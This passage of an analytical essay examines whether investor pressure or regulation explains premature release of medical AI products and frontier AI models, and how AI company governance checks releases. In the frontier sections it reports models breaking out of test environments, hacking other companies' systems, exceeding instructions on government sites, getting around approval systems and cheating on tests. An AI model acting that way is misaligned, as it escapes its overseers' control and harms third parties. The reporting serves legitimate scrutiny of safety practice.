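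Nobody has yet shown that the new version saves lives, and it still produces many false alarms. At a setting that catches 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis. It also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the evaluation left out 10–30% of sepsis cases.

As with Uber's and Cruise's software, the worst fault in Epic's sepsis model wasn't a last reliability gap that was expensive to close. Epic released a much better version 17 months after the Michigan study, but getting hospitals to switch took longer. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still running the first version in August 2025, nearly three years after the second came out. Some hospitals had turned the alerts off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

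Epic is a profitable private company controlled by its founder, and it has never taken venture capital, so impatient investors can't explain why it released the model without a study like Michigan's. It could easily have paid for one before release, but its customers bought the model without it.

To catch 60% of cases, the second version needed an alert threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Reliability here depends on the hospital as well as the software, so even after a trial by the developer, each buyer needs some testing of its own, whoever pays for it.

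### Watson for Oncology

IBM built Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, to recommend treatments. In 2018, STAT reported that internal IBM presentations from 2017 described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". IBM and the hospital had trained the system largely on invented patients and on the preferences of a small group of doctors. Ovarian cancer had the fewest training cases, with 106. For a hypothetical patient with severe bleeding, the system recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding. STAT found no evidence that the advice had harmed a real patient.

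Most outside tests of Watson measured only how often it agreed with local doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite agreement rates of 33% in Denmark and 12% for stomach cancer in China. In the Chinese study, the rate for ovarian cancer was 96%. Low agreement can reflect differences in the drugs countries use rather than bad advice. Even high agreement wouldn't have shown that Watson was useful, since a system that always agrees with the doctor adds nothing. Abulibdeh's team also describe Watson as FDA-cleared, which seems to be a mistake. IBM sold it as a reference tool for doctors, and so never had to prove to a regulator that its advice helped patients.

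IBM had plenty of cash, but its revenue fell for 22 quarters in a row until late 2017. Its managers were under pressure to show growth, and they presented Watson to shareholders as the source of it. This resembles Stein's model, in which managers cut corners that investors can't see. IBM spent about $4 billion buying health data companies and sold most of the business in 2022, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

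### Babylon Health

The clearest case of a developer that needed investors is Babylon, a British company founded in 2013 that combined video appointments with an AI symptom checker. In June 2018, it announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for British general practitioners, where the average pass mark was 72%. Babylon had chosen the questions itself. Fraser, Coiera and Wong replied in *The Lancet* that the company hadn't shown its system could do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse.

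Under the rules then in force, Babylon could itself certify its symptom checker as a low-risk device. David Watkins, a hospital doctor, did much of the public testing and posted videos of dangerous answers, such as failures to recognise possible heart attacks. Babylon called him a troll and said he had found only 20 genuine errors in about 2,400 tests. If those figures are right, the failure rate was 0.8%, or about two nines of reliability, though Watkins was looking for failures and his tests weren't a fair sample of patients. Britain's device regulator later told him that it shared his concerns.

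Babylon raised $550 million in 2019 and listed in New York in October 2021 at a valuation of $4.2 billion. In 2022, it lost $221 million on revenue of $1.1 billion. It ran out of money the following summer, and administrators sold its main British business for about £500,000.

Babylon appears to have used the exam claim to promote an unproven product while it was raising money. The company's collapse is weaker evidence, because it had little to do with the symptom checker. Most of Babylon's revenue came from American insurers that paid it a fixed sum per patient to cover care, and the care cost too much. Investors had also seen the criticism of the AI three years before the listing and invested anyway.

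### Developers with better evidence

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist checking it. No existing device did this, so its maker, IDx, couldn't claim equivalence and had to go through De Novo review. IDx ran a trial with 900 people at ten primary care sites. It had agreed with the FDA beforehand that the system must detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. The system detected 87% and cleared 91%, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018.

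IDx-DR missed one in eight patients with diabetic eye disease, so it fell short of even one nine (90%) of reliability. Only about 200 participants had the disease, so the true detection rate could have been anywhere from 82% to 91%. The system still wasn't released early, because it had met the standard set for it. That standard reflected the fact that many people with diabetes don't get their eyes examined at all.

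IDx also accepted legal liability for the system's errors, which meant it would have to pay for some of the harm they caused to others. The company took eight years from its founding to reach authorisation. Medicare set a national price for the test in 2022, but sales were slow. A study of insurance records through mid-2023 found only about 15,000 claims for AI tests of this kind.

#### The Swedish mammography trial

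The strongest evidence for any medical AI comes from a trial funded mainly by the Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government, none of which was selling the product. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan for risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas, as Lund University explains.

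The full results appeared in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 12% fewer cancers diagnosed in the years after screening with AI.

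The 12% reduction in cancers between screenings is much less certain than the trial's other results. There were 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Some of the extra 76 might have waited harmlessly until the next screening, and a few might never have caused trouble. The trial took nearly five years and included 106,000 women, and few start-ups have enough funding to last that long. It could show that AI finds more cancers and is no worse at preventing missed ones, but not that it saves lives.

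The wait also meant that most women outside the trial were screened without AI, which at the trial's rates would have found about 1,400 more cancers for every million women screened. Kalra and Groves's argument about self-driving cars applies here too, although nobody could have known in 2021 that the AI would do this well.

#### Pear Therapeutics

Pear sold software to treat addiction and insomnia, such as reSET, a prescription phone app that delivers a 12-week course of therapy. Its products were closer to conventional software than to AI, but they faced the same market. In the main trial of reSET, among patients who weren't addicted to opioids, 40% of those who used the app with reduced counselling stayed abstinent, against 18% of those who had only ordinary treatment. The app didn't work for patients addicted to opioids. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse funded the trial, and the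 FDA authorised reSET in 2017.

Pear went public in December 2021, valued at about $1.6 billion. In 2022, it took in less than $13 million because few insurers agreed to pay for its products. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and sold its assets for about $6 million. Medicare created payment codes for products like Pear's in January 2025, nearly two years after the bankruptcy filing.

Pear's prices may have been too high, and insurers had some reason to doubt that results from a supervised trial would hold for ordinary patients. Even so, a founder who watched both Pear and Epic would learn that a good trial is neither sufficient nor necessary for getting customers.

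### Chatbots, prescriptions and new rules

The FDA regulates only a subset of health AI (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Whether a product is a device depends heavily on what its developer says it is for. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. The company says the service isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. A developer that describes its product this way can reach more patients than any cleared device without running a clinical trial.

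A trial would be worth running because test scores poorly predict what happens when patients use a chatbot. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full descriptions, the chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Chatbot users often left out important details or didn't follow good advice. The models dated from 2024 and today's are far better, but better medical knowledge alone wouldn't close the gap between how chatbots perform on their own and how people perform when using them.

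In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI from the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Under the original plan, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. By the 3/*p* rule, 250 renewals without an error would show only that the AI fails less than 1.2% of the time, which is short of two nines. Doctronic also said its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that figure measures agreement, like Watson's, and comes from a different task.

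The pilot is defensible because renewals are among the safer decisions in medicine, the list excludes commonly abused drugs, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking something they need. The company also had to carry malpractice insurance for the AI. Utah in effect decided that the affordable way to test the AI was to put it into use, with the first 250 cases as the limited release.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors, allowing some programs to recommend a single treatment without clearance. The agency issued draft guidance on testing and monitoring AI devices in January 2025, but the final version is still on the B-list of an FDA agenda, which means the agency will finish it if resources permit. The FDA has also asked for public comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before and after release.

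In December 2025, Medicare announced ACCESS, a ten-year programme that pays companies for managing chronic illnesses with technology and holds back part of the money if too few patients improve. Under a linked pilot, the FDA can let some companies in the programme use devices it hasn't yet authorised while they collect data. These companies can release a device early, but part of their Medicare payment depends on whether enough patients improve.

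### Investors or rules?

| Product | Owner's funding | Proof required before sale | Who paid for the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | Own profits | None | University researchers, after release |
| Watson for Oncology | Large public company | None | Hospitals and researchers, after release |
| Babylon's symptom checker | Venture capital, then stock market | Self-certification | Babylon, then its critics |
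| IDx-DR | Private investors | Trial with agreed targets | IDx, before release |
| reSET (Pear) | Venture capital, then stock market | Clinical evidence | US government, before release |

Among the five companies, more patient investors did not mean better-tested products. Epic had the most patient owner but sold a model that failed its first large independent test. IDx and Pear depended on outside investors, yet both had trial results before they sold anything. They needed those results because no older device was similar enough to support a 510(k) application.

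Five famous cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, and Babylon fits the investor explanation reasonably well. Regulators may also have demanded more of IDx and Pear because their products were riskier. But the broader figures are consistent with the cases. More than 96% of AI devices reached the market through a regulatory route that seldom requires a trial, and their developers had very different finances. If impatience were the main reason for missing evidence, well-funded companies should have run many more trials than the rest, and Lee's recall data show no sign of that.

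Investors' patience matters more when regulators require proof that a product works. IDx needed eight years of funding to reach authorisation, and a developer with nine months of cash couldn't have done the same. Stricter rules alone would therefore favour rich companies and keep some useful products off the market. Pear had investors and proof but not enough paying customers. A company in that position needs insurers that pay more for treatments that work.

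## Release and delay decisions at frontier AI companies

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a new model needs, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject that advice. Outsiders rarely see the advice. They learn about release decisions from company announcements, which tend to describe how careful the company was, and from unhappy employees, who tend to say it rushed.

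### Reports of shortened testing

In May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team agreed that time had been tight but said a week was enough to finish, and OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners.

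The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that people who tested OpenAI's models said they now had days for work that had once taken months, and that they blamed competition. One tester had been given six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and some of the model's dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which evaluated OpenAI's o3 before its release that same month, wrote that it had worked "in a relatively short time".

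A developer can do as much testing in fewer days by running thousands of AI agents at once. But automated tests check for failures that somebody has already thought of, and extra computers do less to speed up the search for unforeseen ones. Neither newspaper reported that OpenAI had released a model after it failed a test, so their accounts describe hurried checking but don't establish early release.

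OpenAI has acknowledged misjudging its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI still released it because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. It had no formal test for flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days later. More months of the same testing wouldn't have helped much, because OpenAI already had the testers' warning before the release.

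The most direct account of competitive pressure dates from December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten OpenAI's models on many benchmarks and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red". The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it. The employees seem to have worried more about quality than safety, but this is about as close as published reporting gets to the choice in the Goel–Okumoto model, because a rival's launch gave OpenAI more to lose by waiting.

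Google has moved quickly too. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, and within days anyone could use it for free. The model card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, followed three weeks later. Outside experts called the six-page document sparse. In 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for major new models. It told TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety and that experimental releases were a way to get feedback. If so, the model may not have been released too early, even though its model card was late, but nobody outside Google could check at the time. Elon Musk's company xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025 and published one the following month.

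In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. The tasks were for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises and earns rewards for success. If a task is flawed, the model can learn to cheat instead of solving it. Reviewers also dismissed some warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

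It later tested how much such flaws matter by training a model only on 80 tasks that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Training only on faulty tasks is much worse than training on a mixture in which 10% are faulty, so the result shows a possible danger but not how large it would be in a real product.

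### Models held back

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying it needed to run more safety tests. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records Altman's reason that weights cannot be taken back once they are out. OpenAI published the model in early August, about three weeks after the planned date. The delay fits the theory of irreversible investment. Three months before the delay, OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, knowing that it could withdraw the model.

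In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking abilities, Gizmodo reported. It gave selected organisations access instead. Anthropic's risk report on the preview version, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), is dated April 7. According to a timeline reproduced in Willison (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards block many requests related to hacking, and Anthropic says many users complained that they block too much. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute worked with the company in the weeks before the launch.

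The public therefore waited nine weeks after the Mythos announcement for Fable 5. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that both companies warned about the pace of AI, released new flagship models and filed confidential papers for a share offering within one fortnight that spring. A company that wanted good news for investors might have released the model then, but the safeguards may also have taken nine weeks.

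A shortage of chips could also be part of the explanation. A company that can't serve a large model to everybody gives up less by restricting it. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, offers the impression that Anthropic's stronger position that autumn came from computing power it rents from Musk's company. That would fit a shortage in the spring.

Sometimes the government made the decision, so the two delays described here are not evidence of a company's patience. Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models until July 1. Officials believed they had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Later in June, after a request from the Trump administration, OpenAI limited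 its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had cleared, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026).

### Four weeks for Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

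On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model even during development, so OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules.

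It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms the Critical rating and describes what had changed:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses hacking requests disguised to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hacking task | 56% of tests | 0% |

Measured in nines, Astra's refusals improved from less than half a nine to just over one. The model's own refusals are only the first barrier, though one nine sounds low for a model that can break into well-protected systems. If separate filters caught 99% of the requests that got through, fewer than one in a thousand harmful requests would succeed. This assumes the barriers fail independently, but a disguise good enough to fool the model may also fool a filter. The meaning of the zero in the second row depends on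 how many tests OpenAI ran. By the 3/*p* rule, 100 clean tests would show only that the true rate is below about 3%.

The length of the delay is uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not announced a release date, and some of the 27 days between the warning and the release would have passed anyway. Earlier training pauses may have delayed Astra further.

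Investigating the Hugging Face break-in was cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, so even the higher figure is less than half a day's sales. The new monitoring is a bigger burden because it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers for as long as OpenAI uses it. The company also mentions "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total.

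OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry, because it was preparing for a share offering and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was ahead of it. Willison (2026) quotes results from the independent tester Artificial Analysis in which Astra, even after the delay, only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index, five points behind Fable 5.1. Astra did better on coding. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

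I think it is fair to criticise OpenAI for pausing in July only after its safeguards had failed in public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks. OpenAI had also begun releasing Sol in June, the same month METR found the model cheating on tests. The August delay is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI based it on test results for a model that had no part in the break-in.

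### The withheld upgrade

Three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had more safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

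Training restarted about four weeks later. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes offline training environments and attacks on them by the company's own models. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Jain told The Wall Street Journal, which Reece quotes, that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It would also go ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

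The fault was closely tied to the model's appeal. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement in doing tasks without human help and planned to launch in October. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle finishes more tasks, but it also gets around more deliberate restrictions.

This is the clearest case of a frontier company applying its own standard and declining to ship. The timing was awkward because OpenAI's developer conference began the next day. Reece expected the news to disappoint users whom Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 had already tempted away. Earlier in the year, The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had missed some of its targets for users and revenue, and a Fortune headline in early December described its revenue growth rate as "reportedly stagnating".

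But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because customers already had new models to buy. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out only the week before. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about a month after it had planned to release 6.1. Raub's warning about golden opportunities applies to a minor upgrade like this one.

By then, OpenAI also had one fewer deadline to meet. Huo (2026) had reported on September 12, in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, that the company would postpone its share offering.

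### The decisions in order

| Date | Decision | Reason on record | Business situation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI tests GPT-4o in a week | Launch date, according to staff | Google's conference a day later | Washington Post |
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card | "Experimental" release | Profitable parent company | TechCrunch |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives testers days | Competition, say testers; automation, says OpenAI | Rivals releasing rapidly | Financial Times |
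| July 2025 | OpenAI postpones open-weight model about three weeks | Release can't be reversed | Little direct revenue at stake | OECD |
| December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 over staff objections | Momentum against rivals | Gemini 3 ahead | Wall Street Journal |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos; Fable 5 follows in nine weeks | Hacking ability | Share offering ahead | Gizmodo, Willison |
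| Summer 2026 | OpenAI pauses training for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in | Share offering ahead | OpenAI |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic pauses riskier training for several weeks | Break-ins during tests | Share offering ahead | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | OpenAI delays Astra by up to four weeks | Possible Critical hacking ability | Behind Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, Axios |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training for about four weeks | Agents exceeding instructions | Share offering postponed | Condon |
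| September 2026 | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse alignment results | Users drawn to Opus 5.5 | Associated Press, Reece |

The decisions listed move from haste to restraint over two years, which could mean that companies became more careful as their models became more dangerous, or that they began to advertise their delays. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. More than 1,100 employees of the leading companies had just signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions".

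### What stays inside the companies

Even the public decisions are hard to reconstruct. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with a 186-page report in which Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after the summer's incidents. That pause was probably under way when the article appeared.

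Early coverage connected OpenAI's September pause with the government websites. A month later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. Both may have contributed. The Associated Press described GPT-6.1 Astra as delayed, while Gangwar described it as cancelled.

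Employees could fill some of these gaps, which is one reason a dispute at OpenAI matters. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that an OpenAI investigation found they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. The three reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

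Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the rules and what the researchers sent. A company can have good reasons to keep details of security flaws confidential, even from an evaluator it works with. But METR was one of the few outside bodies that could check OpenAI's claims, and the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, the press will be less likely to hear about the next objection that is overruled.

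Records like these can disprove sweeping claims, such as that frontier companies never delay a model for safety, but they aren't enough to estimate how often companies release too early, because nobody outside the companies has a list of the launches that went ahead despite objections. The most useful missing documents at OpenAI would be the safety group's recommendations and the leadership's replies. With a few years of these, a researcher could check whether leaders were more likely to reject advice to wait when a rival had just launched or money was short.

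### Funding and cheating rates

Outsiders can test released models, though. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Nines | Owner's funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2.1 | Outside investors |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.4 | Outside investors, then the stock market from November 2026 |
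| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.1 | Largely its own profits |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.3 | Outside investors, then part of SpaceX |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.2 | Largely its own profits |

Google came third among the four companies on reliability with its better model and last with the other, even though it can pay for years of extra work itself. OpenAI, which has the most visible commercial worries, came first. These rankings count against the simple explanation that dependence on investors makes models unreliable.

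Google's failure to rank first in reliability is weak evidence about whether funding matters. If funding had no effect, Google would have only a one-in-four chance of ranking first among the four companies, so it would usually rank lower. Even a perfect match between the companies' rankings for patience and reliability would prove little. Four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and the companies also differ in their staff, training methods and customers.

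Comparing the two Google models is more informative because they have the same owner and source of money, so funding can't explain why their cheating rates differ. One cheated nearly eight times as often as the other, almost as large a difference as the tenfold one between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Flash is Google's cheaper line of models, and Gemini 3.8 belongs to an earlier generation.

A model that never cheats can still fail in other ways. Developers may have trained against scenarios similar to Gray Swan's, and a low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. Repeated runs of only 25 scenarios are also limited evidence.

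OpenAI's delay appears to have been worthwhile. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its instructions, and the version it released about seven weeks later cheated less than any rival model. Without a score for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same scenarios, however, nobody can say how much the extra weeks contributed.

### Competition, money or learning from use

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the pressure to ship. Testers cited it in 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to launch GPT-5.2 soon after a rival had moved ahead. Google had no cash deadline when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A few months later, xAI also released a flagship model without one, while reportedly spending about $1 billion a month. A shortage of money therefore can't be the whole explanation.

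No published document connects a frontier model's release date to a company running out of cash. Capital could still affect release decisions by making it more damaging to lose customers to competitors. A company that has promised investors rapid growth, or signed contracts for years of computing power, would be hurt more by that loss than one with modest plans. In that case competition and capital aren't really separate causes, and a study that controlled for one would understate the effect of the other.

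Both companies slowed down in the summer of 2026 while preparing to sell shares. This doesn't contradict the idea that a coming share offering leads managers to skimp on testing, because Stein's model concerns cuts that investors can't see. After agents broke into other companies' systems, investors could see the problem, and another incident might have damaged offerings that Nolan says could value each company at a trillion dollars. Both companies therefore had a reason to be careful, but mainly about failures that would make the news.

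The delays so far have also been affordable. None in the table lasted longer than nine weeks, and Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that a late developer can win customers back quickly. Waymo, by comparison, kept safety drivers in its paid taxis for nearly two years. No frontier company has yet had to choose publicly between shipping and waiting that long to close a reliability gap, so we don't know how one would behave.

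Developers may also release early because they believe they can learn things from use that they can't learn from tests. They have some evidence for this. OpenAI describes giving its own staff a model built to work for long periods, then withdrawing it after it found ways around the approval system. Each step had looked acceptable on its own, and the company built new tests from what it had seen. This limited release was sensible because the first people exposed to the faults worked for the developer.

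The belief is also convenient for a company that wants revenue, so how it releases a model is better evidence of its motives than what it says. A developer that mainly wanted to learn would limit access to a small group until it had learned something. Anthropic limited its most capable model to selected organisations for nine weeks before it offered the public a safeguarded one. OpenAI also began with a limited group, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it promised Astra to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days". A few days is enough to find a fault that thousands of people run into at once, but not one that occurs once in a million tasks.

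## Whether charters, contracts and investors make safety commitments credible

None of the delays that frontier AI companies have announced lasted much more than nine weeks. A longer delay would put a company's safety promises in conflict with its investors' financial interests. Whether the company kept those promises would depend on its charter, contracts and *safety framework*, the published policy that specifies which test results require it to add safeguards, delay or stop. Anthropic had to publish many of these documents in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI's obligations are partly public because two state attorneys general negotiated them, while Google and xAI have disclosed less.

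Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask who can stop a release at any AI company, whether there is money to sustain the delay, and what happens if managers go ahead anyway.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal status allows directors to hold back a profitable model, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that it doesn't make them directly accountable to the public if they release it.

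To fill that gap, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They elect four of the seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares, which separate votes from money:

| Holder | Votes | Financial stake in this class |
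|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects most of the board | None |
| Seven co-founders (Class F) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| Amazon, Google and other partners (Class N) | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| Employees (Class E) | Certain limited matters | None |

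Public shareholders therefore can't vote out a board that delays a launch. A hostile bidder couldn't either, which removes the takeover threat that makes managers in Stein's model chase a high share price. But the founders still have money at stake, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake.

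The trust is a more unusual check on management, but a slow one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees can choose directors and give advice, but have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop executives from releasing a dangerous model next week, the trustees would have to persuade the board or replace enough of its members before then.

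The trust lacked its board majority for part of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors from the trust and three from shareholders in early October, with one of the trust's seats empty since May. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Executives make the ordinary release decisions. Under Anthropic's current framework, Sharma explains, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other companies already create. The exception is sensible because a company in a race can always make that argument. But the executives who want to proceed may well be the ones who decide whether the case relies heavily on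 it.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, looked in Anthropic's prospectus for a rule that sends a decision about a dangerous model to the board, but didn't recall seeing one. The board does have a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

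#### Who can overrule the trust

Critics suspected for years that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could be overruled. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written while the trust's terms were secret, argued that shareholders could apparently change or abolish it. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque four days before the prospectus came out.

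The published documents partly confirm the suspicion. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, but outside investors can't do it on their own. That protects the trust from a fund that wants quick profits, but not from the people who run the company, whose wealth is mostly in its shares.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a group of experts in AI and ethics, but Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who wrote the paper, were Anthropic's outside lawyers. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may judge conflicts of interest very well, but they would have to rely on others to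 judge whether a model is ready for release.

### Who can stop one at OpenAI, Google and xAI

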